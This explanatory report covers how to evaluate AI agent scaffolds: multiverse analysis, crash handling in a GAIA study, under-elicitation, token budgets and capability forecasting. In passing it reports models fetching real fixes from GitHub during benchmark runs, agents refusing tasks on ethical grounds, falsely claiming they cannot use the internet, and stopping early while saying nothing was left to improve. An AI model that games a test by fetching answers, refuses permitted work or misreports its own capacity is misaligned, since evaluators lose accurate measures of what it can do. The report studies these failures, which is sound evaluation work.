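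The method comes from psychology. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) points out that raw data don't lead to a single result, because researchers have to decide which data to exclude and how to code and transform the rest. Each reasonable combination of decisions produces a different data set. In the paper's example, on whether fertility affects religiosity and political attitudes, analysing only one of these data sets could be misleading. *Multicurious*, a guide by Short et al. (2026), notes that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory.

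Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a closely related method in *Specification curve analysis*. A specification is one complete set of choices. The analyst plots the results of all the specifications as a curve, from lowest to highest, and marks which choices produced each one. The analyst then runs a statistical test on all the results together. Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three findings from two papers, one about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and one about hurricanes with female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

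Language model researchers have applied the same idea to prompt wording. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, most with well over 100 paraphrases of the instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one small model's average performance by 28% and raised a larger version's by 46%. On one task, a model ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. The researchers chose that pair of wordings because the rankings disagreed so much, and scored each wording on only 100 examples, so chance probably contributed to the gap. But wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks in their main analysis.

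Newer models may be less sensitive to prompt wording. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was not a significant difference on so few questions. Even when wording does change scores, it affects a claim about a scaffold only if it changes the gain, which is the difference between the scores with and without the scaffold.

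### How to apply it to an agent comparison

The testers first list the choices that could affect the gain, then drop the options nobody could defend. They should do this before they see any results, so that the results don't influence which options they keep.

| Choice | Options to include | Options to drop | New runs needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Several current models from different companies | Models that can't use the scaffold's tools | Yes |
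| Prompt wording | Several natural phrasings, for both systems | Prompts that contain test tasks | Yes |
| Tools | The same tools for both systems, or each scaffold's usual tools | Open internet access when the solutions are online | Yes |
| Token limit | Two or three limits that users might set | Limits too low for either system to finish | Yes |
| Task subset | The whole benchmark, or the tasks with reliable graders | A category picked for its large gain | No |
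| Crashed runs | Count them as failures, or repeat them for both systems | Repeat them only for the new scaffold | Only to repeat them |
| Scoring rule | Strict or lenient reading of answers | Rules that reject answers known to be correct | No |

The row on tools comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which ran seven models in three coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han discarded their early runs, which had web access, because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

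Testers need to vary the choices in combination, because the effect of one can depend on another. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) sorts the design of coding agents into 12 dimensions and warns against evaluating any of them in isolation. In one of Liu and Han's tests, turning off a Qwen model's reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and raised it by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds. The test had only 45 tasks, so 11 points is five tasks, and some of the difference between scaffolds may be due to chance.

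Suppose the testers of the invented claim choose three models, two prompt wordings and two token limits, which makes 12 settings that need new runs. They can apply two rules for crashed runs and two scoring rules to the same records, for a total of 48 specifications. Running both systems once in every setting takes 4,800 attempts, compared with 2,000 in the original test.

If that is too expensive, they can pick settings at random. The original team spent its 2,000 attempts on five runs of each system in one setting. For the same money, it could have run each system once in each of five settings. Suppose the true gain varies between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points. As an estimate of the average gain over all settings, the original result then has a standard error of

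√(2.4² + 3²) = 3.8 points,

and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 14 points. More tasks or more runs in that one setting would never bring the error below 3 points. With five random settings, it would be √(2.4² + 3²/5), or about 2.7 points.

The report should give the median gain, its spread, the share of specifications with a gain above zero, and the choices that move the result most. The share of positive gains is not a significance test, because all the specifications use the same tasks and many use the same runs. If the scaffold did better on these 200 tasks by chance, it could come out ahead in all 48 specifications.

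To test whether the median gain could be due to chance, the testers can toss a coin for each task and, on heads, swap the scaffold's and the baseline's results for that task in every specification. After doing this for all the tasks, they recalculate the median gain. They repeat the whole process thousands of times. If the scaffold made no difference, the real median should look like a typical one from the shuffled data.

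### Objections to multiverse analysis

The most obvious problem is the number of runs required. Seven choices with three options each make 2,187 combinations, and few teams could run even a tenth of them. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of scaffolds and safety tests, Gringras (2026) listed 29 choices in advance and planned to run between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications, but the published analysis has a main set of 18 and an exploratory set of 384. Teams can reduce the number of runs by sampling combinations at random, and they can vary some choices without any new runs.

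Another objection is that the median counts every option equally, even though some are more plausible than others. Adding three near-copies of one prompt gives that prompt three extra votes. Gringras's results show how much the choice of specifications matters. In the main analysis, a scaffold in which a second agent criticises the first lowered safety scores by 0.8 points, but in the exploratory set, which covered five of the six models, 74.2% of specifications showed a significant improvement from the same scaffold. Testers can reduce the problem by fixing weights in advance, for example by each model's number of users, and by reporting results separately for the most important choices.

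The hardest objection is that a multiverse averages over poor choices. A careful user would avoid bad prompts, so the average may understate what the scaffold can do. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different measures for different purposes. A model developer may want a model's average score over many prompts, while a product developer may want its score with the best one. But the best score among 200 prompts tested on 100 examples depends heavily on luck. A fairer way to represent the careful user is to tune both systems equally on tasks outside the test set, then vary only the choices that remain open.

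### The GAIA study

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) is a good test case because its published tables let readers compare several specifications. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted every question three times. One scaffold was ReAct. The second was a planner-actor-rater design, in which separate roles plan, act and judge the answer, and the third was a planner-executor design, which writes a full plan and then carries it out.

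Starace reports that the choice of scaffold alone changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. That figure is for Claude Opus 4.7 at Level 2, and it depends on how the analysis treats crashed runs. Partway through the study, Anthropic's interface began returning an error code that its own software library couldn't read. This crashed 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 attempts in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 53 in the planner-executor scaffold, but none in ReAct, which used a different web tool. If the crashed attempts count as failures, the planner-actor-rater scaffold beats ReAct by 14 points, 69.8% to 55.8%. If the analysis excludes them, the planner-actor-rater score rises to 83.7% and the gap is 28 points.

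Starace treats the second figure as the corrected one. That figure assumes that the spoiled attempts would have succeeded as often as the others, but those questions may have been harder, because the fault tended to occur when the software had cut earlier material from a long conversation. The gap would be 14 points if all 43 had failed anyway and 31 if all had succeeded. The planner-actor-rater scaffold is clearly ahead in either case, but 28 is near the top of the range.

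The study's main statistic is the highest of the three scaffolds' scores minus the lowest, which can never be negative. Even three identical scaffolds would get different scores by chance. If each score had independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected gap would be 1.69 × 4, or about 6.8 points. The expected gap grows with the number of scaffolds, reaching 9.3 points for five.

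Resampling the questions doesn't solve this, because every resampled gap is also zero or more. The lower end of the interval will almost always be above zero, even if the scaffolds are equally good. All 30 of the study's intervals for this gap exclude zero, but that is weak evidence that the scaffolds differ. For GPT-5.5 at Level 1, the gap was 3.8 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 11.9. But the interval for the difference between each pair of scaffolds included zero, and the widths of those intervals imply that three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points by chance.

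Pairwise differences can be positive or negative, so they are much easier to interpret. The table shows two for Level 2, in percentage points.

| Model | Planner-actor-rater minus ReAct, crashes as failures | The same, flagged runs removed | Planner-actor-rater minus planner-executor, crashes as failures | The same, flagged runs removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +11.2 | +19.3 | +20.2 | +26.2 |
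| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +9.7 | +22.1 | +2.3 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +14.0 | +27.9 | +4.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.8 | +5.8 | −10.9 | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.6 | +1.6 | −4.3 | −4.3 |

ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser and no text editor, while they had web search and an editor. Opus's gain of 14 or 28 points over ReAct could therefore come from the tools rather than from dividing the work between roles. The planner-actor-rater and planner-executor scaffolds had the same tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by only 1 to 4 points, which could easily be chance.

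Some differences between scaffolds remained when the tools were equal, and the better scaffold depended on the model. Haiku scored at least 20 points higher with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with the planner-executor. Both differences are statistically significant.

A test confirms that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model (χ² = 83 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). The test allows for the difficulty of each question but otherwise treats the three attempts as independent, which exaggerates the evidence. With three attempts, the design effect can't be more than 3, and dividing the statistic by 3 still gives p < 0.001.

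Combining the two levels, five models and two treatments of crashed runs gives 20 specifications for each pair of scaffolds, a small multiverse that anyone can build from Starace's tables.

| Comparison | Median difference | Lowest | Highest | Above zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner-actor-rater minus ReAct | +5 points | −7 points | +28 points | 17 of 20 |
| Planner-executor minus ReAct | +6 points | −23 points | +27 points | 15 of 20 |
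| Planner-actor-rater minus planner-executor | 0 points | −11 points | +26 points | 9 of 20 |

A paper that reported only the 28-point result would be accurate, but a typical result for the same two scaffolds is 5 points.

How crashes are counted also affects one of the study's conclusions. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. At Level 1, with the flagged runs removed, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds falls from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. With crashes counted as failures, the gaps are 23, 7 and 13 points, so Opus, the most capable model, no longer has the smallest gap. At Level 2, Opus does not have the smallest gap under either rule.

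Starace registered the hypotheses and methods in advance and lists the departures from them, including the unequal tools. Starace had also planned to run the models with their reasoning modes on, but turned them off to control costs. That could matter a great deal, since a scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help most when the model doesn't reason by itself. Starace also skipped a planned test on questions with secret answers, so some models may have seen the public answers during training.

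### Evidence for large and small scaffold effects

Several other comparisons have found large effects. For example, Epoch AI reported differences of up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, the KTH study found a 29-point gap between two scaffolds, and Wang and colleagues reported a 34-point gain on ARC-AGI-3.

Other studies have found much smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. With the same model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, although the scaffolds may not count tokens in the same way.

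With 50 tasks, however, the study can't rule out a large effect, because the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points. The choice of tasks can also change the measured difference substantially. On the eight tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, one scaffold succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts (69%) and each of the other two in 6 of 16 (38%), a 31-point lead based on only 16 attempts per scaffold.

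Liu and Han's study has more tasks and includes reruns of the same model in the same scaffold. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching between Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as a rerun. Switching the model changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, they compared each pair of scaffolds for four models and could rule out a true difference of more than 5 points in 8 of the 12 comparisons. METR's tests of commercial scaffolds also found no clear winner.

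Gringras's study, by far the largest, collected 62,808 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks and analysed 60,112 of them. Compared with asking the model directly, ReAct and the scaffold with a critic each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points. Both effects fell within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. A third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate workers, lowered the share by 7.3 points.

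These are safety scores, so they don't directly show how scaffolds affect ability. Most of the tests were multiple-choice questions that a model could answer without tools, so a scaffold couldn't add much, and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool. GAIA, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3 require many steps, which gives a scaffold more chances to help or do harm.

Averages can also hide large effects on individual models. On questions that test whether a model agrees with users to flatter them, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average change across models was close to zero. Liu and Han found a similar reversal. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks, but with a DeepSeek model it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks.

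Some of the largest differences come from a fault in one of the systems. OpenCode probably did poorly with the Qwen model partly because, unlike Claude Code, it didn't ask the model to continue when a long reply reached a length limit. In Gringras's map-reduce scaffold, the workers almost never saw the answer options. Restoring the options on 200 questions recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. In a study that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The interface to the model can also matter. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and a standard one.

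Part of the disagreement also comes from how researchers summarise their results. "Up to 15%" and "as much as 28 points" describe the most extreme result, while 0.8 points is an average over models and benchmarks. Both kinds of figure can be correct for the same scaffold.

The correction to the invented claim assumed that true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points, and Liu and Han's results provide a rough check on that prior. After subtracting noise, their 12 differences on the larger set of tasks imply a standard deviation of about 3.8 points around zero, or about 1.8 without the two large OpenCode deficits. The invented 6-point gain would shrink to about 4.3 points with the first value and 2.1 with the second, compared with the earlier estimate of 3.7. However, all three scaffolds were established products. A new scaffold could gain much more over a baseline that cuts off replies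 or lacks a necessary tool, but most of that gain might disappear if the baseline were fixed.

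## Check for the opposite error, under-elicitation

A faulty baseline inflates a scaffold's gain and makes the model look less capable than it is. This second error, under-elicitation, matters even to people who don't care about scaffolds. The corrections described so far can't fix it, because most of them lower a reported gain and none shows what the model could have done in a better test.

### Why published tests can show too little

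Testers work under limits that a determined user doesn't share. They may have to pay for thousands of attempts, so they cap spending on each one. They have little time to improve the scaffold, and stronger models have often come out by the time anyone reads the results. A user with one goal can spend their whole budget on a single task, try many setups and keep the one that works.

In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described cost per success, a measure proposed by the security company Irregular. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, and it shows what a determined user would have to spend. In AISI's tests with the largest budget, an attempt cost about $10 on average. If each attempt at some task had a 5% chance of success, a success would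 cost about $200. That is cheap for someone who badly wants the result and can recognise it, even though a 5% pass rate looks low in a table of results.

### When to ask for the maximum and when for the average

A government deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards should ask for the attainable maximum, the most a capable user could get out of the model. A company choosing a scaffold for routine work should ask for the average gain, because it will usually run the agent once on each task and accept the result.

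Both can be right about the same data. In the earlier five-run example, the scaffold solved 46% of tasks on an average attempt and 65% at least once in five attempts. The company should plan for 46%, while the government should consider 65% if users can tell which attempt succeeded. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, likewise recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

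The highest measured score can differ from the highest attainable score. A safety tester who picks the best of eight scaffolds needs to test it on fresh tasks to measure how good it is, just as a team selling a product does.

A model's score also depends on how much the user can spend, and METR (2026) treats it as a curve over expenditure. If the curve flattens early, readers can learn most of what they need from the score at one reasonable budget. If it keeps rising, that score depends on how much the testers chose to spend.

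### How scores rise with the token budget

AISI and Irregular each ran private cybersecurity tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its scaffold summarised earlier work so that a model could continue beyond the amount of text it can read at once. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points:

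score at budget B = score at budget A + points per doubling × log₂(B / A).

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling of the token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warned that its samples were too small for precise success rates and that the pattern might not hold outside cybersecurity.

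In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this on other kinds of task. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. Every model used the same simple ReAct-style scaffold and could submit many answers in one attempt. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published tests typically use and the largest in the study. The last column divides that gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

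| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain | Gain per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |
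| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0 |

Terminal-Bench's score rose nearly as fast per doubling of the budget as FrontierMath's. Its total gain was small because the study extended its budget by less than half. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of that benchmark's problems.

The starting token budget also matters. Some published Terminal-Bench tests stop after the equivalent of about 1 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post on the same research, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

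A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the measured time horizon. In data on cybersecurity and software engineering, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. For the newest models on AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. This horizon requires success 80% of the time, which is stricter than usual. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

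### Would every user get these gains?

McFadyen and colleagues used the same general techniques on every benchmark, so they had little opportunity to fit their method to the test tasks. Their scoring was more generous. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and could try again. In the other half, it received no such feedback, but an attempt still counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

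This is close to pass@k. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain beyond the typical budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer from the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. People asking expert questions usually lack the feedback the model had in the study, so the 15.5-point gain overstates what they would get. Reliable software tests provide much the same feedback.

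The study gave its high-budget systems more compute than its low-budget ones because it set out to measure the effect of compute. Its gains are therefore good evidence that testing on a small budget underestimates a system's ability. They don't show that any scaffold's design improves performance.

The researchers also compared ways of spending the same total budget. Splitting it into ten shorter attempts, and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on SWE-Bench Pro only from 67.3% to 70.1%. The benefit was generally smaller for newer models, which got more out of one long attempt.

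McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because a better scaffold might achieve more. That is reasonable for a user who has the same feedback, but some of the scores could be too high for a user who has to pick an answer without help.

### When agents stop before their budget runs out

A larger limit doesn't help if the agent stops before reaching it. In a case study from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would like. The agent didn't know the judge's taste, but it could ask for a limited number of ratings. As that limit rose, the agent left a growing share of the ratings unused.

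The researchers tried two simple changes. They told the agent that very high scores were possible and advised it to keep testing different ideas. They also replaced the agent with a fresh copy whenever it submitted its work, and gave the new copy a summary and the earlier files. Together, the changes roughly doubled the score at every allowance. For GPT-5.5 with an allowance of 1,000 ratings, telling the agent that high scores were possible was alone enough to raise the score from 0.133 to 0.412.

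Telling the agent to work harder was less useful. In 13 of 15 such runs, it said it had nothing left to improve, although on average these runs had used less than half of their ratings. A scaffold with a manager and several sub-agents did not help.

These gains need the same checks as any others. The researchers tried several prompts and scaffolds on the same five judges they used for the reported results, so the best combination probably benefited from some luck. But luck is unlikely to explain most of a doubling in the score, which rose with all five judges. Tests on new judges would give a better estimate of the gain.

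The improved agents also used more compute. With 1,000 ratings, the scaffolds that restarted the agent or shortened its history used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the prompt alone, and the score rose with tokens at about the same rate. These scaffolds mainly kept the agent working, which makes them a good remedy for under-elicitation, but a simpler baseline that used as many tokens might have done as well. The agent also learned from the prompt that a score near 9 was achievable and that 4 was far from the best, which a user with a new problem often wouldn't know.

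In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post on the blog joelbkr, Joel Becker and a colleague at METR argue that other benchmarks have the same problem. They had expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off as agents made more attempts, but the scores kept rising. The score within a single attempt did usually level off over time, so the rise came from making many attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. This is legitimate on RE-Bench because an agent can usually see its score as it works. If the visible score is noisy, the winning attempt needs to be scored again.

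Their other examples are less direct:

- **PostTrainBench** gives an agent ten hours to train a small model. Several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, and longer runs tended to score higher. But better agents may also be the ones that work longer, so this doesn't show that extra hours would have helped the others.
- **PaperBench** asks agents to reproduce machine-learning papers. In the original test, people scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long, and their score was the best of three attempts.
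- **WeirdML** has unusual machine-learning tasks that would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of work. Agents spend at most a few dollars on each.

The post predicts that recent models would do much better on these benchmarks with larger token budgets. That is plausible, but only the RE-Bench argument is based on a measured curve. The post also acknowledges uncertainty about which kinds of task stop benefiting from more tokens.

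### Old models in published research

Even a well-run test can mislead readers about AI if it used an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor (*Frontier Lag*, 2026) measured how common this is. They searched for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 and used an AI model to pick out 18,574 that tested a named model on applied work, such as medicine, law or coding. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

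The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Gringras and Salahshoor found test dates in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could analyse, and assumed the other tests took place 180 days before publication. If they had assumed no delay, the median gap would be 14.84 points, and with a delay of a year it would be 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

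That similarity suggests the usual delay may be longer than 180 days, but the papers that stated a date aren't a random sample. 28% of medical papers stated one, compared with only 5% of coding papers. The median was positive in every field and under every assumed delay, so the existence of some lag is well supported, but the 10-point figure is much less certain.

A lag is also different from under-elicitation in the strict sense, which is a test's failure to bring out what a given model can do. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the papers' tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model. But they found that many papers omit settings that could affect results. Only 21.2% of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on.

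Gringras and Salahshoor use nine downgrades to illustrate how weak settings might combine, together taking a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This drop isn't a measurement of under-elicitation, because six of the nine effects are estimates based on loosely related tests and the other three come from comparisons that also changed the model. Multiplying the effects also assumes that they are independent, and an error in any of them changes the final score.

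### How to improve elicitation without overfitting

A tester can fix under-elicitation by improving the prompt, tools and budget, but doing this on the test tasks brings back the selection problem. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, tries to prevent both errors. It asks researchers to set a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of development. They also have to look for and fix glaring failures, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report negative results too, so colleagues can see how many methods were tried before one worked.

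The International Network's guidance, which draws on this protocol, suggests that testers explore freely with two to five of a benchmark's tasks, use 70% to 80% for tuning, and keep 20% to 30% for a single final test. They shouldn't look at the final group until they have finished making changes.

Keeping separate tasks for the final test protects against overfitting but makes the measured gain less precise. If the team in the invented claim had kept 50 of its 200 tasks for the final test, the standard error of the gain would have been 4.8 points instead of 2.4, even with five runs of each system. The smallest gain it could reliably detect would have been about 14 points. The International Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a team with few tasks would do better to tune on fewer of them or find new ones for the final test.

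METR's March 2024 guidelines also separate development tasks from test tasks. The aim is to estimate the performance someone could get from a model with a moderate amount of further work, so the guidelines treat failures differently depending on how easy each one would be to fix.

| Type of failure | Example | On the development tasks | On the test tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
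| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult concept | Try to improve the model or scaffold | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step and runs out of tokens | Try to fix it, or decide to correct for it everywhere | Follow the decision made during development |

Testers can't invent new remedies for real failures after they see the test results, which is the main protection against overfitting. METR also asks them to check whether the development score is much higher than the test score, to explain every failed test run in writing, and ideally to let another team try to improve the result. METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

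The rules for spurious failures suit a safety test, but they would bias a comparison between scaffolds if testers applied them to only one system, because they mostly raise scores. METR warns against using reruns or exclusions to lower a score. Testers must also use judgement to decide which failures are spurious. A team comparing two scaffolds should have people classify failures without knowing which system produced them, and then fix both systems in the same way.

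### Signs that a test showed too little

The clearest sign of under-elicitation is a score that is still rising at the budget limit. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve nearly flat if it rose by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens, a rate equivalent to less than 1 point per tenfold increase. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens.

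The rule is sensitive to chance. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes are enough to make a curve count as rising, and with 12 FrontierMath problems, one is enough. The curves also can't fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. A steep rise over several doublings is much better evidence than a small rise at the end.

A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit either. A cap on the number of steps may have ended the attempts first, or the agent may have given up. Readers should check how much of the budget the agent used and why its attempts ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, about a third of the Terminal-Bench attempts without feedback ran out of tokens. Almost all the others ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, and a different scaffold might have improved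 those attempts.

The other signs are in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. AISI points out that a pass rate alone can't show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks. AISI studied 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faults in tool use.

METR's guidelines list many failures that can make an agent score below its ability. A model may refuse a task on ethical grounds, claim that it can't use the internet when it can, or wait for approval from a user who isn't there. It may submit an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. The tools may crash, or the grader may reject a correct answer. If an agent fails many easy tasks, one of these faults is a more likely cause than a lack of ability. A score far below the one the developer reports is another reason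 to check the setup, since some providers run a model with settings that weaken it.

In the invented claim, the baseline failed 120 of the 200 tasks. If refusals or broken tools caused 12 of those failures, and the model would otherwise have succeeded, fixing these faults would raise the baseline to 46%, the same as the new scaffold. The same faults may also have lowered the scaffold's score, so the team would have to repair and rerun both to find out how much of the gain remained.

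## Use the corrected gain in a capability forecast

How much sooner a better scaffold will get AI systems to a given level of ability depends on the size of the gain and on how fast systems are improving anyway. Forecasters can add the gain to a benchmark trend, convert it into a multiplier on the time horizon, or express it as an equivalent increase in training compute. An inflated gain distorts all three calculations, usually the last one most.

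### Points on a benchmark trend

Dividing a gain by the monthly rise in the best score converts it into months of ordinary progress. If the best score on the invented benchmark rises by 1.5 points a month, the reported gain of 6 points equals four months of progress. The corrected gain of 3.7 points equals about two and a half months, and the 1.7 points due to the scaffold's design equal just over one.

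Which of the two corrected figures to use depends on the trend. If the trend's scores come from tests with a small, fixed token budget, and the forecast is about users who will pay for more tokens, 3.7 points is the better figure. If users' spending on tokens has risen along with the scores, the trend already includes the effect of extra compute, so 1.7 points is better.

A straight line also works only over a short range, because scores level off as they approach 100%. A common alternative is an S-shaped curve, on which the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise at a constant rate. If that curve rises by 1.5 points a month at around 43%, a six-point gain represents four months of progress from 40% to 46%, but about 16 months from 90% to 96%.

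### A multiplier on the time horizon

METR's time horizon has no ceiling of 100%, and it has grown roughly exponentially. If a scaffold multiplies the horizon by f, it is worth log₂(f) doublings, so

time gained = log₂(f) × doubling time.

The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster includes. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put it at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table shows what these rates imply if a paper reports a multiplier of 1.5 and the corrections lower it to 1.2.

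| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Time gained if f = 1.5 | Time gained if f = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 115 days | 52 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 77 days | 34 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 52 days | 23 days |

Multipliers of this size can appear when testers change their software. For the same update, METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. On the old task set, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, a factor of 1.5. o3 had horizons of 94 and 78 minutes, a factor of 1.2. Both models scored significantly higher in Vivaria. But on the new task set, which shares many tasks with the old one, GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, and o3's was 116 and 119, so a multiplier from one set of tasks may not apply even to a similar set.

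Most papers report gains in percentage points rather than time horizons, but a forecaster can roughly convert between them. METR fits a curve on which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes, which implies that the log-odds fall by about 0.57 per doubling. Raising a score from 40% to 46% increases the log-odds by 0.245. Dividing by 0.57 gives 0.43 doublings, which multiplies the time horizon by about 1.35. The corrected gain of 3.7 points gives a multiplier of 1.2, and the 1.7 points from design give 1.09.

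This assumes that all the benchmark's tasks are about equally long. If their lengths vary widely, many are too easy or too hard for a small improvement to change their outcome, so the same gain in points implies a larger multiplier.

With a doubling time of 131 days, a multiplier of 1.35 equals about two months of progress, half the estimate from the benchmark trend. The estimate is lower because a doubling every 131 days would raise this kind of score by about 3 points a month, twice the rate assumed earlier. The assumed speed of progress therefore affects the estimate as much as the gain does.

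The same multiplier can also represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with human working time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A scaffold that doubled an older model's horizon from 5 minutes to 10 may do far less for a model that can already complete tasks of several hours.

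### An equivalent increase in training compute

Points on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the method. If a model trained with compute C and given the method performs as well as a plain model trained with compute C′, then

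compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" covers methods including prompting, scaffolds, tools, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on special data. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. When a method needed further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

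If training compute doubles every nine months, an older estimate for large models, a fivefold increase would take 21 months and a twentyfold increase 39 months. Models would reach the same performance sooner than that, because training methods also improve.

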